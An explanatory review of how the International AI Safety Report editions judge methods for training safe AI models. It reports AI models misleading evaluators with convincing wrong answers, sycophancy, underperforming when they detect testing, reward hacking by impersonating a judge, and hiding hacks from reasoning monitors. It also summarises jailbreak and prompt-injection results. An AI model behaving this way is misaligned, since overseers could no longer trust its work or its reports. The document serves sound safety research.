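# How the International AI Safety Report 2025 judges methods for training trustworthy AI models

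## What the report concluded, and how later editions changed the wording

The *International AI Safety Report* is a recurring review of research on general-purpose AI, meaning models and systems that can do many kinds of task, such as the large language models behind chatbots. It covers what these systems can do, what risks they bring and how developers can reduce those risks. The countries at the first AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, agreed to support the report, and Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs it. An interim version, the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), appeared in May 2024. The first full edition (Bengio, 2025) followed in January 2025, and the second (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) in February 2026.

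Ninety-six experts contributed to the 2025 report. Thirty countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN nominated an advisory panel, and companies including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft reviewed the text. The UK Government started the process and provided operational support. It also commissioned the 2026 edition, according to a press release from the Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report. Twenty-nine nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU nominated panel members for that edition, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026). The writers have full discretion over the content, and Bengio has final responsibility for it. Their stated job is to set out the evidence without recommending policy. They judge methods by weighing other people's experiments, which for the 2025 edition had to be published before 5 December 2024.

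### Training, and three standards for judging it

Section 3.4.1 of the 2025 report covers changes to the model itself, rather than the filters and monitors developers place around it. In pre-training, the first of two main stages in making a model, developers feed a neural network huge quantities of text, code or images. An algorithm adjusts the network's weights (the numbers that determine its output) until they capture the patterns in that material. This takes weeks or months on tens of thousands of specialised chips and produces a base model with broad knowledge but no settled way of responding to users.

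To fine-tune a base model, researchers give it tasks, mark good answers as positive examples and mistakes as negative ones, and update the model to favour the good answers. In the standard version, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the marks come from people's ratings. Fine-tuning uses very little human supervision compared with the trillions of data points used in pre-training, so Bengio doubts that it can fully remove harmful knowledge the model has already learned.

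The 2025 report sets three standards for a trained system. A system behaves safely if it avoids harmful mistakes, such as giving out dangerous information or malfunctioning in ways that hurt people. It is robust if it behaves safely in a wide range of circumstances, and adversarially robust if it does so even when someone is trying to make it fail.

Researchers have found that chatbots are more likely to act harmfully in languages that were scarce in their training data. If a Swahili speaker asks an innocent question and gets a dangerous answer, that is a failure of robustness. It is a failure of adversarial robustness when an English speaker deliberately exploits the same weakness, by translating a request for bomb instructions into Swahili because the model would refuse it in English.

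In the first paragraph of Section 3.4.1, Bengio concludes that there has been progress but that "no current method can reliably prevent even overtly unsafe actions". The executive summary has almost the same sentence, with "outputs" in place of "actions".

### Two claims that are easy to run together

The corresponding section of the interim report, Section 5.2, opened with the milder claim that no approach could ensure that general-purpose AI would be "harmless in all circumstances". This rules out only a guarantee, so it would be true even of a model that failed once in a billion conversations.

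The International AI Safety Report 2025 states that no method reliably prevents even obviously harmful outputs, such as instructions for committing crimes. These ought to be the easiest to prevent, because developers have identified them in advance and trained models against them. If no method reliably prevents them, no method can guarantee harmlessness. But the lack of such a guarantee would not show that no method reliably prevents these obvious harms.

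The 2024 interim report and the 2025 report both contain a harsher and a milder claim, so the change in wording does not show that the writers changed their minds. The interim report's executive summary already made the harsher claim, that current methods "have not reliably prevented even overtly harmful general-purpose AI outputs". The 2025 report kept the milder one in Section 3.2.1, where Bengio writes that computer scientists cannot give guarantees of the form "System X will not do Y". It also moved the harsher claim from the summary to the section on training, and changed it from a statement about the record ("have not") to one about what any current method can do.

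Bengio, Clare and colleagues' *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (2025), published in November, is devoted to safeguards and risk management. It is the only one of the four documents that states neither claim flatly.

| Edition | No guarantee of safety in all circumstances | No reliable way to stop obvious harms |
|---|---|---|
| Interim report, May 2024 | Section 5.2: no approach can ensure that systems are "harmless in all circumstances" | Executive summary: methods "have not reliably prevented" overtly harmful outputs |
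| 2025 report, January 2025 | Section 3.2.1: no guarantees that "System X will not do Y" | Section 3.4.1: no current method "can reliably prevent" overtly unsafe actions |
| Second Key Update, November 2025 | No direct statement; overall effectiveness "remains uncertain" | No direct statement; sophisticated attackers still get round safeguards |
| 2026 report, February 2026 | Section 3.3: safeguards "do not reliably prevent harmful behaviour in all contexts" | Section 3.3: developers "cannot fully prevent" well-known and overtly harmful actions |

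In the November update, Bengio and colleagues describe tangible progress with significant gaps. They write that safeguards can reduce specific vulnerabilities, but that their overall effect is uncertain and experts disagree about whether current approaches are sufficient. The update emphasises how little is known, whereas the 2025 report judged that the methods fail.

The 2026 report returned to both claims, with two differences. For obvious harms, it replaced "reliably prevent" with "fully prevent". This is a milder criticism of developers' methods, because a safeguard can be reliable without preventing every harm. Its Section 3.3 gives no reason for the new wording, so the change may not be significant. The section also covers filters, monitors and human oversight, whereas the 2025 verdict was about training methods. The admission that obvious harms still get through therefore applies to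 a much larger set of defences.

Both versions concern what a user can extract from a model, not how much harm follows. Bengio noted in 2025 that it was unclear how widely people used jailbreaks (inputs that make a model comply with requests it was trained to refuse) to cause harm outside research.

### Reading the adjectives as a rating

Readers have to infer from the adjectives how far researchers have shown each method to work reliably in real use, because no edition grades the methods on this. The 2025 report describes the benefit of adversarial training, in which developers train a model on attacks built to make it fail, as "limited". Major developers use it and it helps, but attacks still succeed. The report calls results on scalable oversight, which uses AI to help people judge work they could not judge alone, "preliminary". Some experiments were encouraging, but at that point no one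 had used the methods to train a general-purpose system. The report describes provably safe designs as "theoretical".

The words "limited", "preliminary" and "theoretical" rank methods from those in daily use to those that exist only on paper. The ranking is usable, but "limited" describes how well a method works, while "preliminary" and "theoretical" describe how far the research has got. A widely used method can still be weak. For example, Bengio and colleagues found that almost all the leading models of 2026 used adversarial training, and that these models were persistently vulnerable.

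The 2026 report comes closer to rating the methods. One of its tables lists each safeguard's benefit and open problems, and the text separates widely used methods from those that have had little use in production systems, such as interpretability (the study of a model's internal computations) and formal verification. The report still gives no grades, perhaps because, as Bengio and colleagues write in the November update, the field has few shared metrics for assessing how mature safeguards are or how well they perform in the real world.

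### Why nobody can put a number on the risk

Both claims stem from the difficulty of measuring risk. According to the 2025 report, no viable technique can rigorously quantify the risk of unforeseen failures in a large general-purpose system, and no practical technique gives even an approximate guarantee.

Other industries do have numerical risk estimates. The interim report gives the example of nuclear power, where operators must keep the estimated chance of a radioactive release beyond the plant below one in a million. Engineers can attempt that estimate because they designed the components and can trace how the failure of one affects the rest. In general-purpose AI, by contrast, an algorithm sets billions of numbers, and developers cannot say what most of the resulting components do. Bengio compares the current understanding of these systems to that of growing brains or biological cells,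 rather than that of aeroplanes or power plants.

Testing is the natural substitute, and it works up to a point. If a model passes all of 3,000 randomly chosen test prompts, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about one in a thousand. This bound holds only for prompts from the same pool. Real users bring thousands of languages and tasks that nobody planned for, and attackers search for the rare prompt that fails. Evaluation frameworks such as HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models) widen the pool by testing many combinations of task, user profile and language, but Bengio considers it likely impossible to list every real situation in advance. Untested cases turned up quickly for OpenAI's o1 model. Users found ways round its safety fine-tuning within days of its release in 2024, and researchers had publicised a reliable jailbreak within three weeks.

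In October 2025, Bengio, Clare and colleagues' *International AI Safety Report First Key Update* (2025) raised a further difficulty. It described studies in which models detected that they were being evaluated and behaved differently, for instance by underperforming. When that happens, running more tests does not help, because a model's behaviour in tests no longer represents its behaviour with users. The evidence came mainly from laboratory settings, and the update cited other work that found these abilities too weak to cause harm in deployment. Four months later, the 2026 report described the behaviour as more common and warned that dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release.

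### Safety by design

Some researchers hope to guarantee safety through a system's design, since testing may not be able to. The 2025 report describes one such "safe-by-design" proposal, which has three parts. A specification states which outcomes people want and which they won't accept, in some cases in plain language. A world model approximates cause and effect and predicts the outcome of each action the system could take. A verifier checks every candidate action against those predictions and blocks any that would lead to an unacceptable outcome.

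Suppose such a system controlled a hospital drug pump. The specification forbids doses that stop the patient's breathing. The system proposes a dose, and the world model uses the patient's weight and other medicines to predict the range of effects. The verifier allows the dose only if the predicted probability that the patient stops breathing is below an agreed limit, ε.

Unlike spot checks on a language model, this produces a number for the risk, ε. But that number is reliable only if the world model is accurate. If there is a probability δ that the world model is wrong about something that matters, the real risk can be as high as roughly ε + δ. Nobody knows how to measure δ, which is itself the probability of an unforeseen failure.

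Bengio presents the approach as attractive because mathematical bounds may hold outside the situations in which developers trained and tested the system. People could also inspect the reasoning, since it would rest on explicit logic and probability. The approach might also allow systems that advance science without acting autonomously, which would avoid some of the risks of highly autonomous AI.

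In early 2025 all of this was still theory. No one had demonstrated a practically useful, provable guarantee for a general-purpose model, and Bengio expected that guaranteed-safe systems would need significant technical advances and perhaps a different architecture. (Eight months earlier, the interim report had called such guarantees "not possible" with current models and methods; "yet to be demonstrated" is a little warmer.)

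The drug pump example understates the obstacles because the pump's forbidden outcome is easy to state and its environment is limited. For a chatbot, the world model would have to predict what a stranger will do with an answer, and the specification would have to define harm. The 2025 report acknowledges elsewhere in Section 3.4.1 that researchers do not know how to specify abstract values, such as avoiding harmful actions, in a form they can use for training.

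The 2026 report covers the subject briefly and with some skepticism. Section 3.3 discusses mathematical proofs that a model will satisfy certain safety conditions, and lists three problems with them. The proofs assume that the testing context matches the deployment context, they are untested against many types of adversary, and they cannot currently scale to large models. The first problem is the most damaging, because the main advantage described in the 2025 edition was assurance beyond the tested situations. The two editions may not cover quite the same methods, since a proof about a finished model differs from a check on each action. Still, Bengio and colleagues report significant debate among experts over the promise of formal verification, and name no case in which it has secured a large model.

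The meaning of "safe-by-design" has also changed. In the November update, Bengio and colleagues apply the term to RLHF, although it offers no guarantees. A developer who uses the phrase may mean methods that offer guarantees or methods that don't.

### What follows for rules

Regulators cannot set a ceiling on the failure rate of AI models, as nuclear regulators do in their field, if no one can estimate the rate. The International AI Safety Report 2025 therefore concludes that frameworks for safety training need, for now, to focus on the processes developers use to search for new failures, respond to them and mitigate them before they cause unacceptable harm. Although the report recommends no policy, this comes close to doing so, and its passage on misuse goes further, describing a requirement for live monitoring and response on potentially dangerous systems as "critical" for limiting the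 damage.

Some evidence suggests that fast responses work. In one study that the 2025 report cites, a system blocked more than 95% of attacks of a given kind after being given a single example. The proposal's weakest point is that someone has to notice that first example. Bengio acknowledges that best practice for detecting and handling new failures is unclear, and that the research moves too fast for rules to keep up easily. A year later, Bengio and colleagues added that developers vary widely in how much they disclose about their safeguards. A regulator could confirm that a company had searched for failures, but would have little basis for judging whether it had searched hard enough.

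## Training on human feedback and AI-assisted supervision

Many of the 2025 report's criticisms of current training concern what RLHF rewards.

Developers usually begin with a model that has learned to imitate example answers through supervised fine-tuning. They collect two of its answers to the same prompt, and a person picks the better one. Developers gather many of these choices instead of asking for scores, because people find it easier to compare two answers than to score one.

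Nobody could pay people to rate every answer a model produces during training, so developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict the choices. It takes a prompt and an answer, y, and outputs one number, r(x, y). Call the answer the rater preferred y₁ and the other y₂. Training adjusts the reward model to reduce this loss, averaged over all the pairs:

loss = −log σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) )

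The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns the gap between the two scores into a probability that a rater prefers y₁. If the preferred answer scores 2 points higher, that probability is about 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. If it scores 2 points lower, the loss is 2.13.

The formula takes into account which answer the rater chose, but not why. If raters liked long answers because they held more facts, the reward model may learn to score answers by their length. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), current approaches often learn correlations like this instead of the causes of people's feedback.

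Developers then train the language model itself, π, to write answers that score highly while staying close to the model it started as, π₀:

maximise E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π₀ )

The first term is the average score of the model's answers. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities for different answers have moved from their starting values, and β sets how strongly that movement is penalised. The reward model learned from ordinary answers, so its scores for very unusual text are unreliable. Without the penalty, training could push the model towards strange text that raises the score without improving the quality the score should measure. Researchers call this reward hacking.

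A stronger penalty holds back bad changes to the model, but it also holds back real improvements. In the exact solution to this objective, each answer's probability is its starting probability multiplied by e^(r/β), then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. Suppose β is 0.5 and a slick wrong answer scores one point more than a plain right one. If the two began equally likely, the trained model will give the slick answer e², or about 7.4, times as often. A larger β would shrink that ratio.

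It is unclear how much of a model's safety comes from reinforcement learning, the last stage of training. Google DeepMind's interpretability team applied supervised fine-tuning to a Gemini model that had only been pre-trained. The team concluded that most of Gemini's safety-relevant properties seem to come from pre-training and supervised fine-tuning, not reinforcement learning, but warned against assuming the same of other model families. There is better evidence that reinforcement learning can add unwanted behaviors.

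### Why approval is a poor guide to benefit

Bengio's central objection is that a user's approval is an imperfect proxy for the user's benefit. An invented example shows how training can go wrong even when raters are fairly good at their job. Suppose evaluators approve 90% of right answers, and a model could adopt either of two strategies:

- Strategy A is right 50% of the time, and evaluators approve 30% of its wrong answers. Its approval rate is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 60%.
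- Strategy B is right 45% of the time, but its mistakes are harder to spot, so evaluators approve 60% of them. Its approval rate is 0.45 × 0.9 + 0.55 × 0.6 = 73.5%.

Training favours B, even though it is the less accurate strategy. This happens whenever evaluators approve more than about 35% of B's wrong answers, which is only slightly higher than the share of A's wrong answers they approve.

The 2025 report bases its claim that this happens in practice on an experiment by Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They used two tasks for which they could establish the right answer independently. In one, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a Python program, which counted as correct if it passed a full set of tests.

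Wen and colleagues trained models of about seven billion parameters, small by 2024 standards, with three rewards. For the reading task, they used one reward model trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and another trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where the public votes between two models' answers. For programming, they rewarded the model when its program passed the two simplest tests. A pilot had shown that human evaluators wrote only 2.4 simple tests per program on average, and this reward matched human verdicts almost as well as one person's verdicts matched another's.

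They then hired 35 freelancers, who had three minutes to judge each reading answer, and 10 students, who had ten minutes to judge each program. The evaluators did not know whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Evaluators' error rate, before and after RLHF | Share of wrong answers approved, before and after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
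| Reading, reward from judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, reward from Chatbot Arena | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, reward from two simple tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely rose in any of the three cases. In the first, the evaluators did worse than chance. They still made an effort. Those judging programs spent slightly longer on the ones written after RLHF and tried slightly more tests.

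Training had made the models better at making wrong answers convincing. On the reading task, they invented statistics, quoted the passage selectively and no longer contradicted themselves partway through an argument. Their faulty programs were harder to follow, so evaluators relied on running a few tests, which the programs passed. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, accuracy improved and the models misled people far less often. This suggests that the problem came mostly from the reward rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

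These percentages can't be assumed to apply to 2026 products, because the models were small and the evaluators, who had no help, might have made fewer mistakes with more time or expertise. But hurried, unaided raters are common in real training. Wen and colleagues point out that much crowdsourced feedback comes from anonymous users who spend perhaps a minute on each judgement. They also tested a detection method based on a model's internal activity. It had previously caught deliberately planted misbehaviour almost perfectly, but here it did little better than guessing.

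Models can also win approval easily by agreeing with the user. Bengio cites research in which several widely used chatbots sometimes matched their stated views to the user's regardless of the truth, which researchers call sycophancy. Recent models still show a related kind of deference. According to EconoTimes' *Misleading Advice Drives 46.7% Relative Decline in Gemini 3.1 Pro Test Score* (2026), Google DeepMind researchers gave Gemini 3.1 Pro plausible but wrong advice on a benchmark of computer tasks, and its pass rate fell from 67.4% to 36.0%. Warning it to watch for bad suggestions recovered only part of the loss. Some of the drop may be ordinary obedience, since following a user's suggested method is usually right.

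### A penalty in the wrong place

Training can also teach a model to hide things from an automated overseer. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of misbehaviour. In October, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) described a training run in which Google's penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning.

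The figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). Over the course of training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less common in the reasoning, but the shortcuts did not go away. Features of the solutions that tend to accompany reward hacking became 26% more common, and the share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the penalty was applied without access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts at roughly the same rate.

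That comparison makes it fairly clear that the penalty led the model to mention fewer of its hacks, though it still mentioned nearly two-thirds of them at the end of the run. The size of the effect is less certain, because this was one small run that Google did not use in any production model. Google cites the episode as an example of why it does not penalise what models write in their reasoning.

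### Which problems looked fixable in 2023

Researchers had expected much of this. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) sorted the method's weaknesses by whether they arise in the human feedback, the reward model, or the policy, which is the language model being trained. It also separated problems that better practice could solve within RLHF from fundamental ones that would need another method.

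| Part of RLHF | Examples they thought fixable | Examples they thought fundamental |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | Careless mistakes; biased or unrepresentative raters | People cannot judge hard tasks well, and a model can mislead them |
| Reward model | Wrong lessons from correct labels; the cost of checking the reward model | One score cannot represent a diverse society; an imperfect score invites reward hacking |
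| Policy | Unstable training; vulnerability to attack | Failure in new situations, even after correct rewards |

Of the problems with human feedback, cost has eased the most. Developers now use AI models to supply some of the feedback, which greatly increases its volume. For some mathematics and programming tasks, they also use programs instead of human raters to check the final answer. Neither change removes the problems in the right-hand column. The programs work only where somebody already knows the answer, and AI raters have their own weaknesses. In the experiments in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026), AI judges working without examples were easy to exploit even on school-level mathematics problems.

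People who must judge hard tasks now have some help. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) cites earlier studies in which AI critics helped people find flaws in summaries and code, although the critics sometimes invented flaws too. The objection about a diverse society still applies as it did in 2023, because r(x, y) in the formula above is a single number, however much people disagree about the answer.

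### Debate

Experiments on scalable oversight test whether an evaluator can steer an AI system to do a task correctly when the evaluator could not do the task or check the result alone. Debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, is the best-studied method. Two AI systems, often copies of one model, argue for opposing answers. A weaker judge, either a person or another model, picks the winner, and the winner gets the reward.

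Debate depends on errors being easier to check than to find. A judge who cannot verify a forty-step proof may still be able to confirm that step 17 divides by zero once an opponent points to it. If this holds in general, false answers become hard to defend, and training should favour true ones. Debate fails if the judge is persuaded by rhetoric, or if a false argument is so convoluted that nobody can show where the error is.

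The International AI Safety Report 2025 cites positive results for debate only from a simple reading-comprehension task, and describes results in mathematics and other areas as mixed. Elasky and colleagues suggest this is partly because the debaters in the successful reading experiments could see a passage that the judge could not, so they could help simply by quoting from it. The advantage shrank when the judge could read the passage too. The judge can already see the whole of a mathematics problem, so a debate helps only if it makes the judge better at checking.

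Much of the 2025 work on debate was theoretical, including a protocol meant to deal with convoluted arguments. Elasky and colleagues single out one experiment from that year, in which Joshua Engels and colleagues compared four oversight games. Debate had the highest success rate at a fixed gap in ability between overseer and system, but the success rate fell in every game as the overseen system grew stronger.

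The most encouraging training result came in August 2026 from *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026). RLAIF is RLHF with an AI judge in place of the human rater. The researchers trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as judge. In the ordinary version, the judge read the solution and decided whether the final answer was correct. In the debate version, the model also played a critic, which attacked the solution before the judge decided. The judge gave eight verdicts each time. If six favoured the solution, the solver scored 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure what was happening.

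Without a critic, the model learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or the critic. It did so about 90% of the time before a third of the training was complete, and its reward kept rising as its accuracy fell. With a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak. The peaks were close, at 72.6% without debate, 74.7% with it, and 77.3% for a model trained on the correct answers, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. Kenton and colleagues care more about the stability than the extra two points, and they are right to, because developers with no answer key cannot tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

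The debate needed careful balancing. In early runs with no word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer attacks and won almost every time, because the judge was biased towards length. Limits of up to 150 words stopped this but left less room to explain subtle errors. Kenton and colleagues also told some critics to confirm correct solutions, but those critics still learned to nitpick because they scored only when the judge rejected a solution. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic began inventing quotations, though letting the solver reply brought accuracy almost back to its level with the normal judge.

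Elasky and colleagues studied when a critic helps without any training. They tried five pairings of a stronger model with a weaker judge on programming and logic puzzles. Debate improved the judge's verdicts in three pairings, mostly by stopping it from endorsing wrong answers. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. Neither condition held in the other two pairings, where debate had no effect. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but a developer could test both conditions before relying on a debate.

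Human judges may gain more from debate than AI judges do. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which 507 people judged claims about unfamiliar science and technology. The researchers arranged for about half of them to start with a mistaken general belief about the topic. Reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised the share of correct judgements from 41.3% to 57.6%. A single AI adviser, which might argue for either side, did not help. Results varied among AI judges. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though the fall was not statistically significant.

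The human result is an improvement, but 57.6% is not far above chance when there are only two options, and a reward that is wrong two times in five would be a poor guide for training. Pooling several people's judgements in a weighted vote raised accuracy to 65.3%. Carro and colleagues also write that the benefit carried over to related questions, where accuracy went from 50.6% to 58.4%, but their own significance test gives a p-value of 1.0 for that change, which does not support the claim.

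Kenton and colleagues trained a general-purpose model through debate, which goes further than anything Bengio could report in January 2025, but they did so only as an experiment and only on mathematics. Debate's clearest success in training is therefore on problems with known answers, where developers need it least. Kenton and colleagues regard extending it to tasks without known answers as the most critical open question.

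### When the feedback is right and the model still fails

Even if debate worked perfectly and every reward in training were correct, a model could still learn the wrong rule. For example, suppose a medical chatbot is trained only on questions about adult patients, and raters approve each time it gives the correct adult dose. The rules "give the right dose for this patient" and "give the adult dose" would earn the same reward in training, and would lead to different answers only when a parent asked about a child.

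This is why Casper and colleagues classed failure in new situations as fundamental, and the 2025 report takes the same view. More varied training data would fix the chatbot, but only if someone thought beforehand to include children. Bengio also mentions methods by which a model estimates its own uncertainty and flags unusual cases. These could help in situations that nobody anticipated, if the model's estimates remain accurate there, where they are hardest to check.

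Language models commonly make up citations, biographies and facts, which researchers call hallucination. The International AI Safety Report 2025 judges that developers can reduce hallucination but not yet eliminate it. They can fine-tune a model to be more accurate about both the world and its own competence. They can also let it consult a database, check its claims one at a time, or warn the user when an answer looks unreliable. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) can work against the fine-tuning, because if raters prefer a confident guess to an honest "I don't know", the reward model will learn to score the guess higher.

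## Training models to resist misuse

The failures described so far can happen without anyone trying to cause them, but some people look for failures on purpose. Developers can train models to resist such people in three ways. They can teach a model to refuse harmful requests (adversarial training), try to make it forget dangerous knowledge (unlearning), or keep dangerous material out of pre-training so that the model never learns it.

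### Adversarial training

A developer collects attacks, some written by people hired to break the model and others generated by algorithms. An attack might disguise a forbidden request, hide it inside another task or build up to it over a long conversation. The developer pairs each attack with the answer the model should have given, usually a refusal, and fine-tunes the model until it refuses that attack and others like it. This training leaves the dangerous knowledge in the model but reduces the range of requests that elicit it.

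Ideally, training would find the weights θ that do best against the worst possible attack, a:

minimise over θ [ maximum over a of L(θ, a) ]

L is the loss, which is high when the model complies with the attack. Nobody can compute that maximum, because a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) has 10¹⁰⁰ possible prompts of only 20 tokens. Developers instead train against the worst attacks they have found. Each update to the weights comes from the gap between the model's answer and the answer the developer wanted, so somebody has to find an input that makes the model fail before there is a gap to correct.

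Bengio and colleagues call the result a game of "cat and mouse", in which developers patch each weakness after it is discovered. Some misuse gives developers no clear example to train on. If an attacker splits a harmful task into innocent-looking questions and asks them in separate conversations, each answer may be acceptable.

In January 2025, Bengio judged that attackers generally kept the advantage, because they could make a model misbehave with only moderate effort.

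### How often attacks succeed

In a public competition later that year, almost 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts to get 22 leading models to break set policies, according to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025). Over 62,000 attempts succeeded, or roughly one in 29. Attempts to extract confidential information succeeded 29.8% of the time when participants hid the attack in material the model would read, compared with 7.8% when they typed it to the model directly.

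The one-in-29 success rate understates how vulnerable the models were, because it counts every clumsy attempt. On the researchers' benchmark, a single query produced violations for 20% to 60% of the behaviours tested, depending on the model. With ten queries, the figure approached 100% for most models. The attacks also worked on models that had not been in the competition.

Developers found lower attack success rates in their own tests. Bengio and colleagues report that, in developers' tests of major models released between spring 2024 and summer 2025, prompt injections (inputs designed to get round a model's safeguards) succeeded about half the time when attackers had ten attempts. The rate fell slightly over that period.

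A 50% success rate after ten attempts is compatible with very different rates after a hundred. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, p, then 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰ = 0.5, which makes p about 6.7%. The attacker would then succeed within a hundred attempts with probability 1 − 0.5¹⁰, or 99.9%. But if the first attempt succeeded against half the targets and no attempt ever succeeded against the other half, the success rate would be 50% after ten attempts and still 50% after a hundred.

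Real attempts are unlikely to be independent. An attacker who learns from each refusal should do better over time, while one who keeps repeating a trick the model already resists will get nowhere. VentureBeat reported figures on Claude Opus 4.6 from Anthropic's February 2026 system card (a developer's published account of a model's testing). When the model was operating a graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. If attempts were independent, that rate would produce a success within ten tries 86% of the time and almost always within 200. The actual rate after 200 attempts was 78.6%, so some targets must have been much harder than others. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed. A success rate is therefore of little use unless the setting and the number of attempts are also known.

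Staff at the UK's AI Security Institute test models by looking for "universal jailbreaks", which are general ways of getting round a model's safety rules. In December 2025 the UK government reported that the time they needed to find one had risen from minutes to several hours between model generations, roughly a 40-fold increase. They could still bypass every system in some way.

The improvement is uneven. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the institute's work, Davies reports that getting past safeguards took five hours for biological misuse but ten minutes for other harmful content. Scores on capability benchmarks explained only about 10% of the variation in models' resistance to jailbreaks. Davies concludes that the gains come from developers' investment in safeguards, not from the models becoming more intelligent. If that is right, the problem is unlikely to disappear just because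 models become more capable.

OpenAI has since reported a large gain from training models to refuse. In the company's tests of jailbreaks for cyberattacks, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI chose those tests, and outside experts can be more inventive. In the spring of 2026, the AI Security Institute's testers found a universal jailbreak for an earlier model, GPT-5.5, that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

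Whether a new model appears to improve on earlier ones can also depend on the test. Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result yet on a prompt-injection benchmark run by an outside company, Gray Swan. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* objected that the model and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking prompt injections, and that Anthropic had reported this quietly beneath a reassuring headline. Both can be right, since Anthropic's system card shows Mythos 5 scoring between two earlier models on safety tests for coding and computer use, which means it did worse than one of them.

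### Unlearning

Adversarial training leaves dangerous knowledge in the model, and a new jailbreak may expose it. Unlearning is meant to remove that knowledge. Developers typically use two sets of text, one on the subject the model should forget and one on subjects it should remember.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested a leading method called circuit breaking. It changes a model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers as it processes text. If h₀(x) stands for the original activations on a text x, and h(x) for the new ones, training aims for:

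- h(x) ≈ h₀(x) when x is harmless
- h(x) · h₀(x) ≈ 0 when x is dangerous

A dot product of zero means that the new activations point in a direction unrelated to the old ones, so later layers no longer receive the signals they previously used to build an answer. Small sets of added weights redirect the activations.

The method can make a model fail a test on the forbidden subject, but the test doesn't show whether the knowledge is gone or only blocked. Retraining the model on the subject can show which, because blocked knowledge comes back quickly, whereas lost knowledge must be learned again from the beginning.

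Models have so far regained unlearned knowledge quickly. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples, far too few to teach a model virology, reversed unlearning. When O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their circuit-broken models on ordinary Wikipedia text, the protection soon stopped working. That text had nothing to do with biological threats, so the models must have had the knowledge all along.

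This was the 2025 report's main criticism of unlearning, and later work has supported it. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026), researchers who propose a defence often report that it withstands fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of examples. When other researchers attack these defences, the best last for only several hundred steps (updates to the weights). Methods that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

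Bengio also questioned whether fully unlearning a harmful skill would be enough, because a model might still manage the task by combining harmless skills it had kept.

### Filtering the pre-training data

The 2026 report says that removing harmful examples from training data prevents malicious fine-tuning "10 times more effectively" than defences added later. Its evidence is *Deep Ignorance*, and the "10 times" refers to how much retraining the models withstood, not to how much less harmful material they produced.

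O'Brien and colleagues trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, changing only the data. They compiled a keyword list from 24,453 documents on biology that could be relevant to weapons, then flagged any training document containing at least two of the terms. About 92% of the pre-training documents passed this filter. A small language model could then classify the flagged documents to keep the harmless ones, using an estimated 0.83% of the computing needed for training.

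In the main part of pre-training, the researchers discarded every suspect document to be cautious, which removed 8.4% of the total. For the final part, they compared this approach with the two-stage filter, which cut the share of documents removed from 9.4% to 5.0%.

The researchers measured the models' knowledge with multiple-choice questions that are harmless in themselves but cover related biology. Always choosing the longest of the four answers was enough to score 46% on the standard version of this exam, so they dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. On a harder version, in which the models could not compare the options, the filtered models scored no better than chance. Filtering did not worsen their performance on unrelated subjects.

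O'Brien and colleagues then tested the models as an attacker would, fine-tuning them for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text they had filtered out. The filtered models still resisted the attack, whereas earlier defences had failed within several hundred steps. This is good evidence that keeping a model from learning something is a more durable defence than making the model unlearn it.

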